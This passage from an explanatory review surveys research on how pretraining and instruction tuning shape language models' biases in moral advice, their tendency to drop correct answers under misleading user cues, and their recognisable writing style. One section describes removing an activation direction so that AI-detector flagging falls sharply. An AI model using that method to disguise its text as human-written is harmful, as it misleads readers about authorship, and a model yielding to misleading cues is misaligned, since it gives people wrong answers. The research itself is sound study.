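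"Pretraining" here also covers several differences between the models. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in the text they learned from, and the experiment doesn't show which of these matters. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike, so the replication narrows the possibilities a little. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky suggest that the mix of text, how it is filtered and how it is split into tokens could all contribute, but they tested none of these.

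### Moral advice before and after chat tuning

Cheung and colleagues studied two biases that can make a model's moral advice inconsistent. One is omission bias, a common human preference for letting harm happen over causing equal harm by acting. The other is a tendency to answer "no" whatever the question, which they did not find in people.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the "no" bias with an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias tends to answer "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, which amounts to advising you to stay. It also tends to answer "no" when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help, so its advice reverses even though the situation is the same.

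Testing for omission bias requires changing the situation itself. Suppose the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, so helping means staying where you are. A model with omission bias recommends staying on the call in the first situation and staying with the roommate in the second, because those options require no action.

In the first of the four studies, 285 people, chosen to represent the US population, responded to 22 dilemmas, as did GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 13 were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The other nine set a person's own interest against the common good, for instance over saving water in a drought. In these nine, the models were more altruistic than the people. In the moral dilemmas, the models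 usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than the people.

The second study, with 474 people, used reworded versions of the dilemmas. It found omission bias again, and it found the "no" bias in most of the models. The third study, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly.

404 Media reports that people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question, while the four models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. Some of what looks like altruism in these models may therefore be a preference for leaving things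 as they are.

Only the fourth study concerns tuning. It compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version had strong omission and "no" biases but the other two did not.

Centaur also had further training but didn't show these biases, which suggests that they come from something specific to training an assistant, not from further training in general. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of answers are "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases". That may be true, but this comparison can't show that ratings caused the biases, because the chat version had also learned from example answers.

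The comparison also covers only one family of models, and the cross-tuning results suggest that another base model might respond differently to the same training. As with the lotteries and syllogisms, the base model may appear unbiased only because its answers have little to do with the question.

### What a lean towards "no" consists of

A yes-or-no answer can change for several reasons unrelated to morality. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a study that asked language models how to direct a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The model has to choose which of two groups dies, and its choices over many scenarios are supposed to show whose lives it values more. Oh and Demberg first reproduced the earlier results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using 50,000 scenarios. They then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and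 "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

Changing the scenarios' labels almost completely reversed the model's apparent values. With the new labels, it nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer. With the old labels swapped, so that the first scenario on the page became "Case 2", the model strongly preferred "Case 1" regardless of who would die. A study that used only one set of labels would have mistaken a label preference for a moral view.

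*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports what looks like independent evidence of a "no" bias. Braun asked five tuned models differently worded questions about legal texts. In English, the models gave between 31% and 203% more negative answers to questions such as "Is this clause valid?" than to neutral questions such as whether the clause is "valid" or "void". German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun also asked the models whether they disagreed that the clause was valid, so that "no" meant it was valid. Four of the five still said "no" more often than they had chosen "void" in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means.

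The last step doesn't follow, because answering "no" to the disagreement question means that the clause is valid. The number of "no" answers should therefore be about the same as the number of "valid" answers in the neutral version. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option, the equivalent of "valid", 2,915 times in the neutral version, but it answered "no" to the disagreement question only 1,390 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than expected. Braun's English results fit a bias towards judging clauses invalid better than a bias towards the word "no".

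In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by giving 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models in more than 1.35 million trials. Huang varied whether the question was about approving or opposing an action, which answer appeared first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. The effects are on a scale from −1 to 1.

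Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had the largest ordinary yes–no effect, at −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards whichever answer came last. With neutral labels, the model had almost no preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had an ordinary yes–no effect of only −0.08, so a test that measured only this effect would have ranked it among the least biased models. With neutral labels, however, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42.

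Sonnet 5 leaned towards the word "yes", so not every developer's tuning produces the "no" bias of 2025. A model with that bias can still give a consistent opinion. When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had another model classify them, the results correlated well with the models' numerical ratings of each option (median 0.87).

Omission bias is harder to separate from these effects. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *OMIT the Action* that earlier work on this bias in language models used only 13 pairs of scenarios and few model families. They built 218 pairs. In one, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, you decide whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and you decide whether to stop them. Saying "no" both times means choosing inaction both times, which leaves the deer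 to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, and in each of the three open families the larger model had the lower rate. These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average was 30% on the selected scenarios, compared with about 17% on a random sample of the whole pool. Inaction always corresponds to "no", so a model that preferred the word "no" would have a high rate even if it were not reluctant to act.

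So it is unclear from the fourth study by Cheung and colleagues what changed when Llama 3.1 was tuned to be an assistant. Tuning may have made it more reluctant to recommend action. It may also have changed how it answers yes-or-no questions in general. Both would be effects of tuning, but only the first would be much help in predicting the moral advice it gives when someone asks an open question.

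### Why the two results can both be true

The two methods can give different answers about the same models, as this invented example shows. It has two base models, P and Q, and two sets of instruction data, X and Y. The numbers are scores for a single bias.

| | Before tuning | After tuning on X | After tuning on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Model Q | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

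Among the four tuned models, the two made from P differ by 0.04, as do the two made from Q, while changing the base model makes a difference of 0.20. The silhouette score is 0.80 when the models are grouped by base model and −0.40 when they are grouped by instruction data. Anyone using this method would conclude that the bias comes mainly from the base model.

Tuning raised every score by at least 0.40, twice the original gap between P and Q, and took both models from a slight leaning to a clear bias. Anyone comparing each model before and after tuning would conclude that tuning causes the bias.

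Both conclusions are numerically correct. The silhouette score depends only on distances between tuned models, and adding 0.40 to every model's values doesn't change those distances, so the silhouette scores would have been the same if tuning had added nothing.

A real score has more parts than this. It helps to write it as

score after tuning = score before + push shared by all tuning + this base model's own response to tuning + effect of this data set + chance.

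Cross-tuning estimates the effect of the data set, and the repeated seeds estimate the effect of chance. Any shift that tuning causes in all the models equally cancels out. The effect attributed to the base model includes both its score before tuning and its particular response to tuning, even though that response happens during tuning.

Before tuning, the belief scores of OLMo and T5 for valid arguments were only 0.07 apart, with OLMo higher. In the twelve retrained models, OLMo scored lower by about 0.3 on average, and the gap was similar with either dataset. In the original tuned models, the gap was 0.82. So nearly all of the difference appeared during tuning, and its direction depended on the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky propose that pretraining may have given the two models different tendencies. But both base models scored near zero, so testing them alone would have shown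 almost no bias.

The same paper contains a possible example of a shared effect of tuning. On invalid arguments, tuning raised the belief scores of both original models, from 0.00 to 0.53 for OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 for T5. This was the only one of the three original tests on which tuning moved both models the same way. The researchers left it out of the cross-tuning experiment, which was sensible for their question, because tests on which the models moved in opposite directions were the most useful for separating the effect of the base model from that of the data.

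### Evidence for a shared push

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found the most direct evidence so far that very different tuning data can have the same side effect. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests. None contained a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is B. When asked questions in chat format, the trained model gave up correct answers in response to such cues at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 examples of code had about the same effect.

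Even without further training, the base model followed cues more often when eight ordinary turns of conversation came before each question. On questions where a tuned model was known to follow the cue, the share on which the base model did so rose from 22% to 69%. In a further test, the same eight texts didn't increase the effect of cues when the researchers wrote them without the user and assistant roles. It seems that the base model already had the tendency to follow cues, and that acting as an assistant in a conversation was enough to bring it out.

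This also changes how to read the earlier comparison by Gupta and colleagues, in which most tuned models followed misleading cues far more often than their base models. The newer paper found that most base models rarely answer correctly in chat format, so they have few correct answers to change in response to a cue. They can answer in plain text, where they often follow cues. When base and tuned models both read plain text, tuning significantly reduced cue-following in four of six models. Tuning increased it only in OLMo 2, from 33% to 43%, and the difference was not significant when the researchers read the answers from generated text.

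The earlier gap probably reflects the format of the prompts more than what the base models had learned. This makes little difference to people who use the assistant, since they always use it in chat format. But it means that the same tuning can appear to add or reduce a bias, depending on how researchers test the base model. The fourth study by Cheung and colleagues needs the same check.

The choice of tuning procedure still matters, even when different procedures push models in the same direction. Meta's assistant and Tulu 3 8B both come from base Llama 3.1 8B, but on the same questions, a misleading cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 0.15 less in Meta's assistant. Tuning can also weaken some biases while adding others. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) compared Llama 3 8B before and after tuning in simple two-player games. The base model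 mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the actions. The tuned model was less biased on average, but unlike the base model, it responded when the prompt suggested a preferred behaviour.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of bias in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, and their method helps connect the two 2025 studies. They asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and looked for answers that a model gave repeatedly. They then asked for the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the model usually still gave its most common answer, and shallow if that answer depended on the original wording.

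Using 4,442 such questions, they followed both kinds through the training of Olmo 3 7B:

| Stage | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Shallow biases multiplied during tuning, but deep ones were mostly present beforehand. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's deepest biases matched the base model's favourite answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for its shallowest. A preference for a particular butterfly is not a cognitive bias in the sense used here, so the parallel is loose. But the "no" bias depends on wording by definition, and if it behaves like the shallow biases, we would expect it to grow with tuning.

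Part of this growth may come from tuned models giving less varied answers. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tested how well models predict the judgments of different groups of people. It found that tuned models made larger systematic errors than their base models and that their answers varied much less. In one Gemma 3 model, tuning reduced variance by a factor of about 33. After such a change, a base model that picks an option 60% of the time might pick it almost every time. The direction of the bias would then come from pretraining, and most of its size from tuning.

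Pretraining can also affect tuning through the reward model, which developers usually build from a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models inherit value biases from the models they start from, and that further training on preferences narrows the resulting differences but does not remove them. Two developers who start from different pretrained models could therefore collect identical ratings and still reward different answers.

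## Changes in grammar, vocabulary and variety

Writing style is easier than cognitive bias to compare before and after tuning, because the comparison doesn't require base models to answer questions. Researchers can give a base model and its tuned version the same opening from a published text, have both continue it, and compare the results with the original continuation. This design, called matched continuation, has supplied much of the evidence that tuning changes style. It may favor base models, since they learn to continue text in pretraining, whereas bias tests can put them at a disadvantage by requiring them to answer questions.

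### Dense sentences and favourite words

Reinhart and colleagues started with 12,000 human-written English texts: academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, speech such as podcasts, and film and television scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, and asked each of these six models to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the results with the second passage. Some models refused some requests or wrote too little, so the main comparison covers the 8,290 texts for which all six produced usable text.

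The researchers described style by counting 66 features from a list that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. The list includes average word length, hedges such as "almost", and passives that leave out who acted. Biber used these features to distinguish kinds of English, since they occur at very different rates in, for example, conversations and research articles.

Present participial clauses and nominalisations show the pattern well. A present participial clause is built on an "-ing" verb and attached to a sentence that already has a main verb. GPT-4o used two in one sentence about a fight: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." A nominalisation is a noun made from a verb or an adjective, such as "development" from "develop". The tuned Llama 3 70B used four when it wrote about schemes that "reduce deforestation, habitat destruction,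 and pollution, while also promoting sustainable consumption patterns". Both features pack a sentence with information that a plainer writer would spread over several verbs.

GPT-4o used participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, "that" clauses as subjects ("That he lost surprised nobody") at 2.6 times, nominalisations at 2.1 times, and phrases joined by a conjunction ("skill and patience") at 1.9 times. It used passives without an agent about half as often as people did. The tuned Llama models also tended to overuse the first four features, while the base Llama models were much closer to the human rates. Larger models came no closer to human style than smaller ones.

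Some of the Llama models' habits can't come from tuning. All four Llama models, base and tuned, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did and used fewer softening words such as "barely" and "nearly". Both GPT-4o models joined clauses this way less often than people did and used more softening words.

The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the source of a passage using only its rates of the 66 features. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven possible sources. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model, and it mistook only 4.2% of the models' passages for human writing. A simpler classifier, which compared one model at a time with human writers, was about 75% accurate for the base Llama models and well over 90% accurate for the tuned models. More flexible classifiers did better on the base models,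 so base-model text differs from human writing more in combinations of features than in any single feature.

GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs and "amidst" in 27%. These words are ordinary enough in a novel, but GPT-4o also used them in genres where readers don't expect them. The tuned Llama models overused some of the same words, such as "palpable", though less heavily, and used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

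The base models' lists of overused words look quite different. The smaller base Llama overused "Deborah" the most, at 52 times the human rate, largely because one document repeated it 308 times. This reflects one unusual text rather than a habit, such as using the same word in a quarter of all outputs.

### Whether the test favours base models

Only the Llama models could be compared before and after tuning, because OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o. The most striking figures, 5.3 times for participial clauses and 23% for "tapestry", come from GPT-4o, so outsiders can't compare them with the model's writing before tuning. It's reasonable to suppose that tuning changed GPT-4o in the same way as Llama, but the study doesn't show this.

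The matched-continuation task is a bigger worry, because it measures how well a model keeps up a style that someone else has supplied. A base model given 500 words of a television script will continue the script because it copies what came before, which doesn't mean it has a natural, human style of its own. On this reading, the result shows only that tuned models keep up a supplied style less well and tend to slip towards the same dense prose.

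In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) criticise continuation tests for this reason. They gave seven tuned open models a description of the situation instead of a text to continue. For a short story, for example, they told the model that it was taking part in an online writing forum and gave it a story idea that a member had posted. The other tasks were spoken conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles and BBC news.

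Nieth and colleagues first measured how much random samples of human writing differed from each other on Biber's features, because any two sets of human texts will differ a little. Every model's writing differed from the human texts by more than this baseline. Nearly all the models overused participial clauses and nominalisations, even without a passage to set the style. The model closest to human writing varied with the kind of text, and bigger models were not generally closer.

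So the dense style of tuned models is not a by-product of continuation tests. But the experiment doesn't show whether base models would have done better, because the researchers excluded them, thinking they were unlikely to follow the instructions. The evidence that base models are close to human style still comes from tasks that suit them.

### More models, and Czech

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran matched continuations with 16 models from several developers, using a collection of contemporary British English and a comparable one in Czech. They compared texts on Biber's "dimensions", which are groups of features that tend to rise and fall together, rather than on individual features. One English dimension runs from involved, conversational language to informational language, and another from narrative to non-narrative.

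Human texts drift too. The second halves of the English texts were noticeably more informational than the first halves, with no model involved. The researchers allowed for this by dividing each model's average shift by a measure of the ordinary variation between halves:

normalised shift = (average difference between the human and model continuations) ÷ (standard error of the difference between the two human halves)

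They then combined a model's shifts on all the dimensions into one number by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B matched human style in English most closely, with an overall shift about as large as the difference between the two human halves. Another base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did well. It is not the tuned model of nearly the same name in the early bias tests. Most models moved towards informational language and towards explicit reference, which means stating who or what a sentence is about instead of relying on the situation. Milička and colleagues thus reached much the same conclusion as the earlier study, using different texts, models from more developers and a coarser measure.

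Their results also depend heavily on the instructions the models received. The base models received only the opening, while the tuned models were also told to continue it in the same manner and style for at least 5,000 words. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long standing instructions that ChatGPT used in 2023, its style became closer to that of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short instruction. Some of a tuned model's apparent style therefore comes from the character that its instructions describe.

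The randomness setting, or temperature, mostly made little difference. The one large exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo in its text-completion mode, which performed very well at the normal setting but second worst of all with randomness turned off.

The changes also differed by genre. Between the completion and chat modes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, news and academic writing changed little, while fiction shifted on the conversational and narrative dimensions. OpenAI had tuned the model behind both modes, so this comparison shows the effect of chat format or chat training and doesn't cleanly compare a tuned model with a base model. In the cleaner Llama 3.1 comparison, the tuned version failed altogether on some texts, and its continuations of them clustered at almost the same point on two dimensions although the originals were spread out.

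Every model was much further from human style in Czech than in English. The best in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall shift near 40, a level that even the worst models in English barely exceeded. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because the Czech analysis adds up eight dimensions rather than six, and the human halves were more stable in Czech, which makes any given shift look larger. The Czech results can't confirm that base models write more like people, because neither davinci-002 nor Llama produced usable Czech.

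### Less variety, by some measures

A model can match people's average rates and still write with little variety. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the variety of opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with that of paragraphs models wrote for the same headlines. The study used base versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral from 2023 and newer, tuned models (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral and GPT-4o).

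They analysed each sentence with a hand-built computer grammar of English, which labels every construction and gives every word a detailed grammatical type, such as "verb that takes a direct object". They then borrowed two measures that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat. If *p* is the share of all constructions that belong to one type, then

Shannon index = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Simpson index = 1 − Σ *p*²

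where Σ means adding up over all the types. A writer who used two constructions equally often would score 0.69 on the first index and 0.50 on the second. One who used the same two constructions 90% and 10% of the time would score only 0.33 and 0.18.

People used the most varied constructions, followed by the older base models and then the newer tuned ones. But the older models used more varied word types than people did, and the newer models used the least varied. Human news writing barely changed between the two years.

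Only 1% to 4% of the newer models' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 35% to 39% of the older models' sentences and about a third of the journalists'. GPT-4o also used very few quotations, em dashes or semicolons, all of which are common in newspapers.

Gude and colleagues link the fall in variety to tuning, but the newer models also belong to a later generation, with different training data, and had a different prompt. The older models' prompt contained only a headline and the first three words of the article. The newer models were instructed to write as a professional journalist and to produce one paragraph of two or three sentences. Those instructions alone would discourage short sentences and stray dialogue. The older models' high score for word types came partly from pronouns like "I" and "you" and other marks of conversation, and you would expect a model that followed the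 newer prompt to use fewer of them.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares each base model with its own tuned version, so the two models don't differ in generation. The pairs came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". The tuned models' stories varied much less in meaning than the base models', even when the researchers asked for several stories at once. With most ways of asking, larger tuned models were less varied than smaller ones.

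Results for vocabulary are less consistent. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reviews earlier findings on variety, including a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which tuning tended to increase the variety of words but reduce the variety of sentence structures and meanings. This is compatible with the other evidence, since a model could use a larger vocabulary, including words like "tapestry" and "cacophony", and still arrange the words in fewer patterns and tell fewer stories. The same review describes a study of computer code in which preference-trained models wrote programs that looked more alike but did a wider range of things, mainly because more of the programs worked. A claim that tuning reduces "diversity" is therefore unclear unless it specifies what varies.

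Tuning doesn't always reduce variety by the same amount. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3 through its training and found that the same sequence of methods affected variety differently depending on the training data.

### Sharing a partner's grammar in conversation

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's sentence structures. Someone who hears "I gave you the book" is a little more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) tested whether tuning changes this in eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models. The data came from 707 written two-person dialogues in which models replaced one speaker from the sixth turn onwards.

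For each reply, Eberstadt listed the grammatical rules in the other speaker's last turn, such as "a sentence can consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and counted how many appeared in the reply. Across eight pairs of base and tuned models, the base models reused 14% to 17% of the rules and the tuned models reused 19% to 26%. Tuning multiplied the odds that a rule would reappear by 1.56.

However, a reply that contains more grammatical structures will share more rules with any text. Tuned models' replies contained more structures, and they also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of different rules, the result reversed, and tuning reduced the odds of reuse by about 40%. The tuned models shared more grammar in total because they wrote more elaborate replies, while the base models were more responsive to the grammar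 of the preceding text.

This fits the view that the continuation tests measure how closely a model follows a style it has been shown. Here too, the base models followed more closely after adjustment for the amount of grammar. The adjustment doesn't isolate a cause, because tuning itself produces the more elaborate replies. The dialogues were also short exchanges from websites for learners of English, and the models could write no more than 40 tokens per turn. In every pair, the tuned model stayed closer in meaning to the previous turn than its base version did.

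### Newer models have newer habits

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier, and some of their habits have already changed. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. The models held conversations, fixed software bugs and wrote school essays.

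All nine models used more rare word combinations than people did. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." In conversation, most of them strung more nouns together, put related words further apart and more often left out an optional "that". Some turned nouns into verbs, as in "calendar it".

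The human comparisons were rough, with film subtitles standing in for chat. Clark and colleagues therefore also compared each model's sentences with versions translated into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but makes the wording more ordinary. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model used it even though a plainer wording existed. Since translation makes almost any text plainer, the differences between models are more informative than the size of any one effect.

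The effects were small for base Olmo 3 and for both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Olmo family, they grew from the base model to the Instruct model and again to Think, the reasoning model, whose results resembled those of the leading commercial models. Because the Olmo models share the same base, this increase suggests that later training matters. The small effects for Llama also suggest that this style differs from the noun-heavy style in the 2024 findings, which a very similar tuned Llama had clearly shown.

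Clark and colleagues suspect that training on checkable tasks rewards compressed language, because the grading program scores only the final answer, not how readable the text is. When they added a length penalty to a model's reward in a small experiment, the model dropped optional words even in phrases it hadn't practised. But newer models need not be harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text difficult, and the gap was statistically clear in eight of them.

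Different developers' models also have different manners. For *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers had AI models guess who had written a text and explain each guess, then pooled the explanations into profiles:

| | Manner | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Hedges claims, points out gaps in its information, uses aphorisms | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the final "and" in a list |
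| Claude | Treats opposing views charitably, dry wit, quiet endings | Spaces around dashes |
| Gemini | Piles up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, invents named sources in news articles | Mixes curly and straight quotation marks |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 shared several of Claude's traits, which were far less common in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Grok 4.7 and Qwen 3.8 Max shared several of GPT's. The profiles are AI models' descriptions of what they noticed, so they are weaker evidence than feature counts. They also include no base models, so they don't show how much of each style comes from tuning.

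Tuning can remove a habit as well as add one. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports a small test in which base Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,000 words of essays and its tuned version used none in about 9,000. The base model also used more headings, bullet points and similar formatting. Four dashes are too few to support a strong conclusion, but the result suggests that a particular tuned model may lack a habit people associate with AI in general.

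These habits affect people's writing when they use a model to edit it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised people's essay drafts. The revisions had 40% to 60% fewer pronouns than the drafts and 57% to 90% more adjectives. When people revised the essays, they typically changed the rate of any part of speech by less than 5%. A model's revision could thus turn an account of someone's experience into an impersonal argument.

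### Where the style lies inside a model

If tuning adds a recognisable style, something in the model's internal activity may correspond to it. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in style and then tried to remove it.

Researchers gave base and tuned models the same openings from news articles, short stories, opinion pieces, college essays and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the human version's length, so that length could not explain the results. Then they ran the texts through detectors, programs that estimate whether an AI wrote a text. Pangram, the most accurate of these, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts as AI-written and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

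A low detection rate doesn't mean that base models write like people, because a detector trained mostly on text from assistants may not recognise a base model's text. Anand and colleagues therefore also used a measure that involves no detector. For every word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in a huge collection of writing from before 2023, and they averaged these lengths. In news articles, the average was 11.7 words for the human continuations, 7.8 for the base models and 5.3 for the tuned models. The order was the same in all five genres. The human figure is inflated because the collection contains some of the sources that the human texts came from, but that doesn't affect the gap between base and tuned models.

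However, base models received the opening as plain text, while tuned models received a request in chat format along with the first part of the opening. When the researchers gave both versions of three models the same plain text, the tuned version still had the higher detection rate, by 90 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 for Qwen2.5 7B. The average gap across all models in the main test was 89 points, so the chat format may account for a good part of the difference for Llama and Qwen. The tuned models also wrote noticeably worse from plain text, which makes these figures hard to compare with the main result.

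To look for the style inside the models, the researchers used the long list of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer as it produces each token. They averaged these lists over texts from the tuned model and over texts from its base model, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction, *v*, that points from the base model's typical activity towards the tuned model's. While the tuned model was writing, they removed whatever part of its activity, *x*, lay along that direction:

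new *x* = *x* − (*x* · *v*) *v*

They used 25 texts to find the direction for each model and to choose the layer where removing it lowered Pangram's rate most. They then tested it on 500 other openings. These are the results for eight of the eleven models:

| Tuned model | Flagged by Pangram before removal | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100.0% | −98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.2% | −95.6 |
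| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | −87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 99.8% | −73.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.0% | −36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99.2% | −9.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 99.0% | −6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 95.6% | −5.8 |

The other three, all mid-sized Qwen2.5 models, fell by 75 to 95 points. In total, seven models in the paper's table fell by at least 73 points, although the number given in the text is eight.

Removing random directions from four of the models lowered Pangram's detection rate by at most 1.6 points, so damage alone doesn't explain the drop. Removing the direction itself also left the texts fairly good. A judge model preferred them to the base models' texts 66% of the time for fluency and 95% for relevance, although it preferred the unaltered tuned models' texts to both. The altered texts were often more direct, with fewer rhetorical flourishes and less formatting. Removing more of the direction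 lowered the detection rate further but made the writing worse, so the direction carries some of the quality that tuning adds, as well as the style.

For most of these models, much of what detectors respond to depends on one direction. It's less clear what that direction represents, because it comes from comparing a tuned model answering a chat request with a base model continuing a document. It might represent acting as an assistant as much as a writing style. The earlier finding that a few turns of conversation can bring out cue-following in a base model makes this plausible.

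Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B come from the same base model, and Pangram flagged nearly all of both models' texts. Removing one direction lowered the flagging rate by 73 points in Llama but by only 6 in Tulu. Since the base model is the same, how a developer tunes a model must affect how the style is stored. In Tulu and Olmo, the style may be spread over many directions or stored in a form that subtraction can't remove.

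### Retraining on one kind of human text

A tuned model can also lose much of its style through a little more training. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, compared 11,000 tweets by people with tweets that four tuned models wrote on the same topics. They then retrained the models on either 800 or 2,000 other tweets by people, using supervised fine-tuning, and repeated the comparison. (They call the ordinary tuned versions "base models", but none of the four is a base model in the sense used here.)

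The table shows how GPT-4o's tweets differed from people's. Each score comes from comparing every tweet by the model with every tweet by a person. It is the share of pairs in which the model's tweet has more of the feature, minus the share in which the person's does. A score of 1 means the model's tweet always has more, and 0 means no overall difference.

| Feature | Ordinary GPT-4o | After retraining on tweets |
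|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Nominalisations | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Capital letters relative to small ones | −0.15 | −0.18 |

After retraining, most of the differences almost disappeared. The model went from using too many hashtags to too few, and its use of capitals did not improve. Retraining also reduced the differences on almost every feature in the other three models.

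Before retraining, GPT-4o's tweets had more contractions and first-person pronouns than people's tweets, whereas models that edited essays removed pronouns. The prompt had asked for a "casual, social media style", and GPT-4o seems to have exaggerated that style. The tweets had only a slight excess of nominalisations, compared with a clear excess in longer texts. A list of AI habits drawn from essays and news would therefore describe these tweets poorly.

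Retraining on at most 2,000 tweets changed the models' writing so much that their usual style can't be the only one they can produce. But Dawkins and colleagues retrained and tested the models only on tweets, which are very short and have obvious conventions. They did not check whether the retrained models would return to their old style when asked for an essay.

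## How ratings and rewards turn slight preferences into habits

A model can pick up a strong habit from raters who only slightly preferred it. Preference training pushes the model towards whatever would score highest instead of reproducing the raters' choices in proportion, so a small but steady advantage can grow into a large change in behaviour. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to show that raters had the preference in question. Some habits also develop without raters.

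### From a rating to a reward

Most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Conversely, if A wins a share P of its comparisons with B, A's score minus B's is ln(P / (1 − P)).

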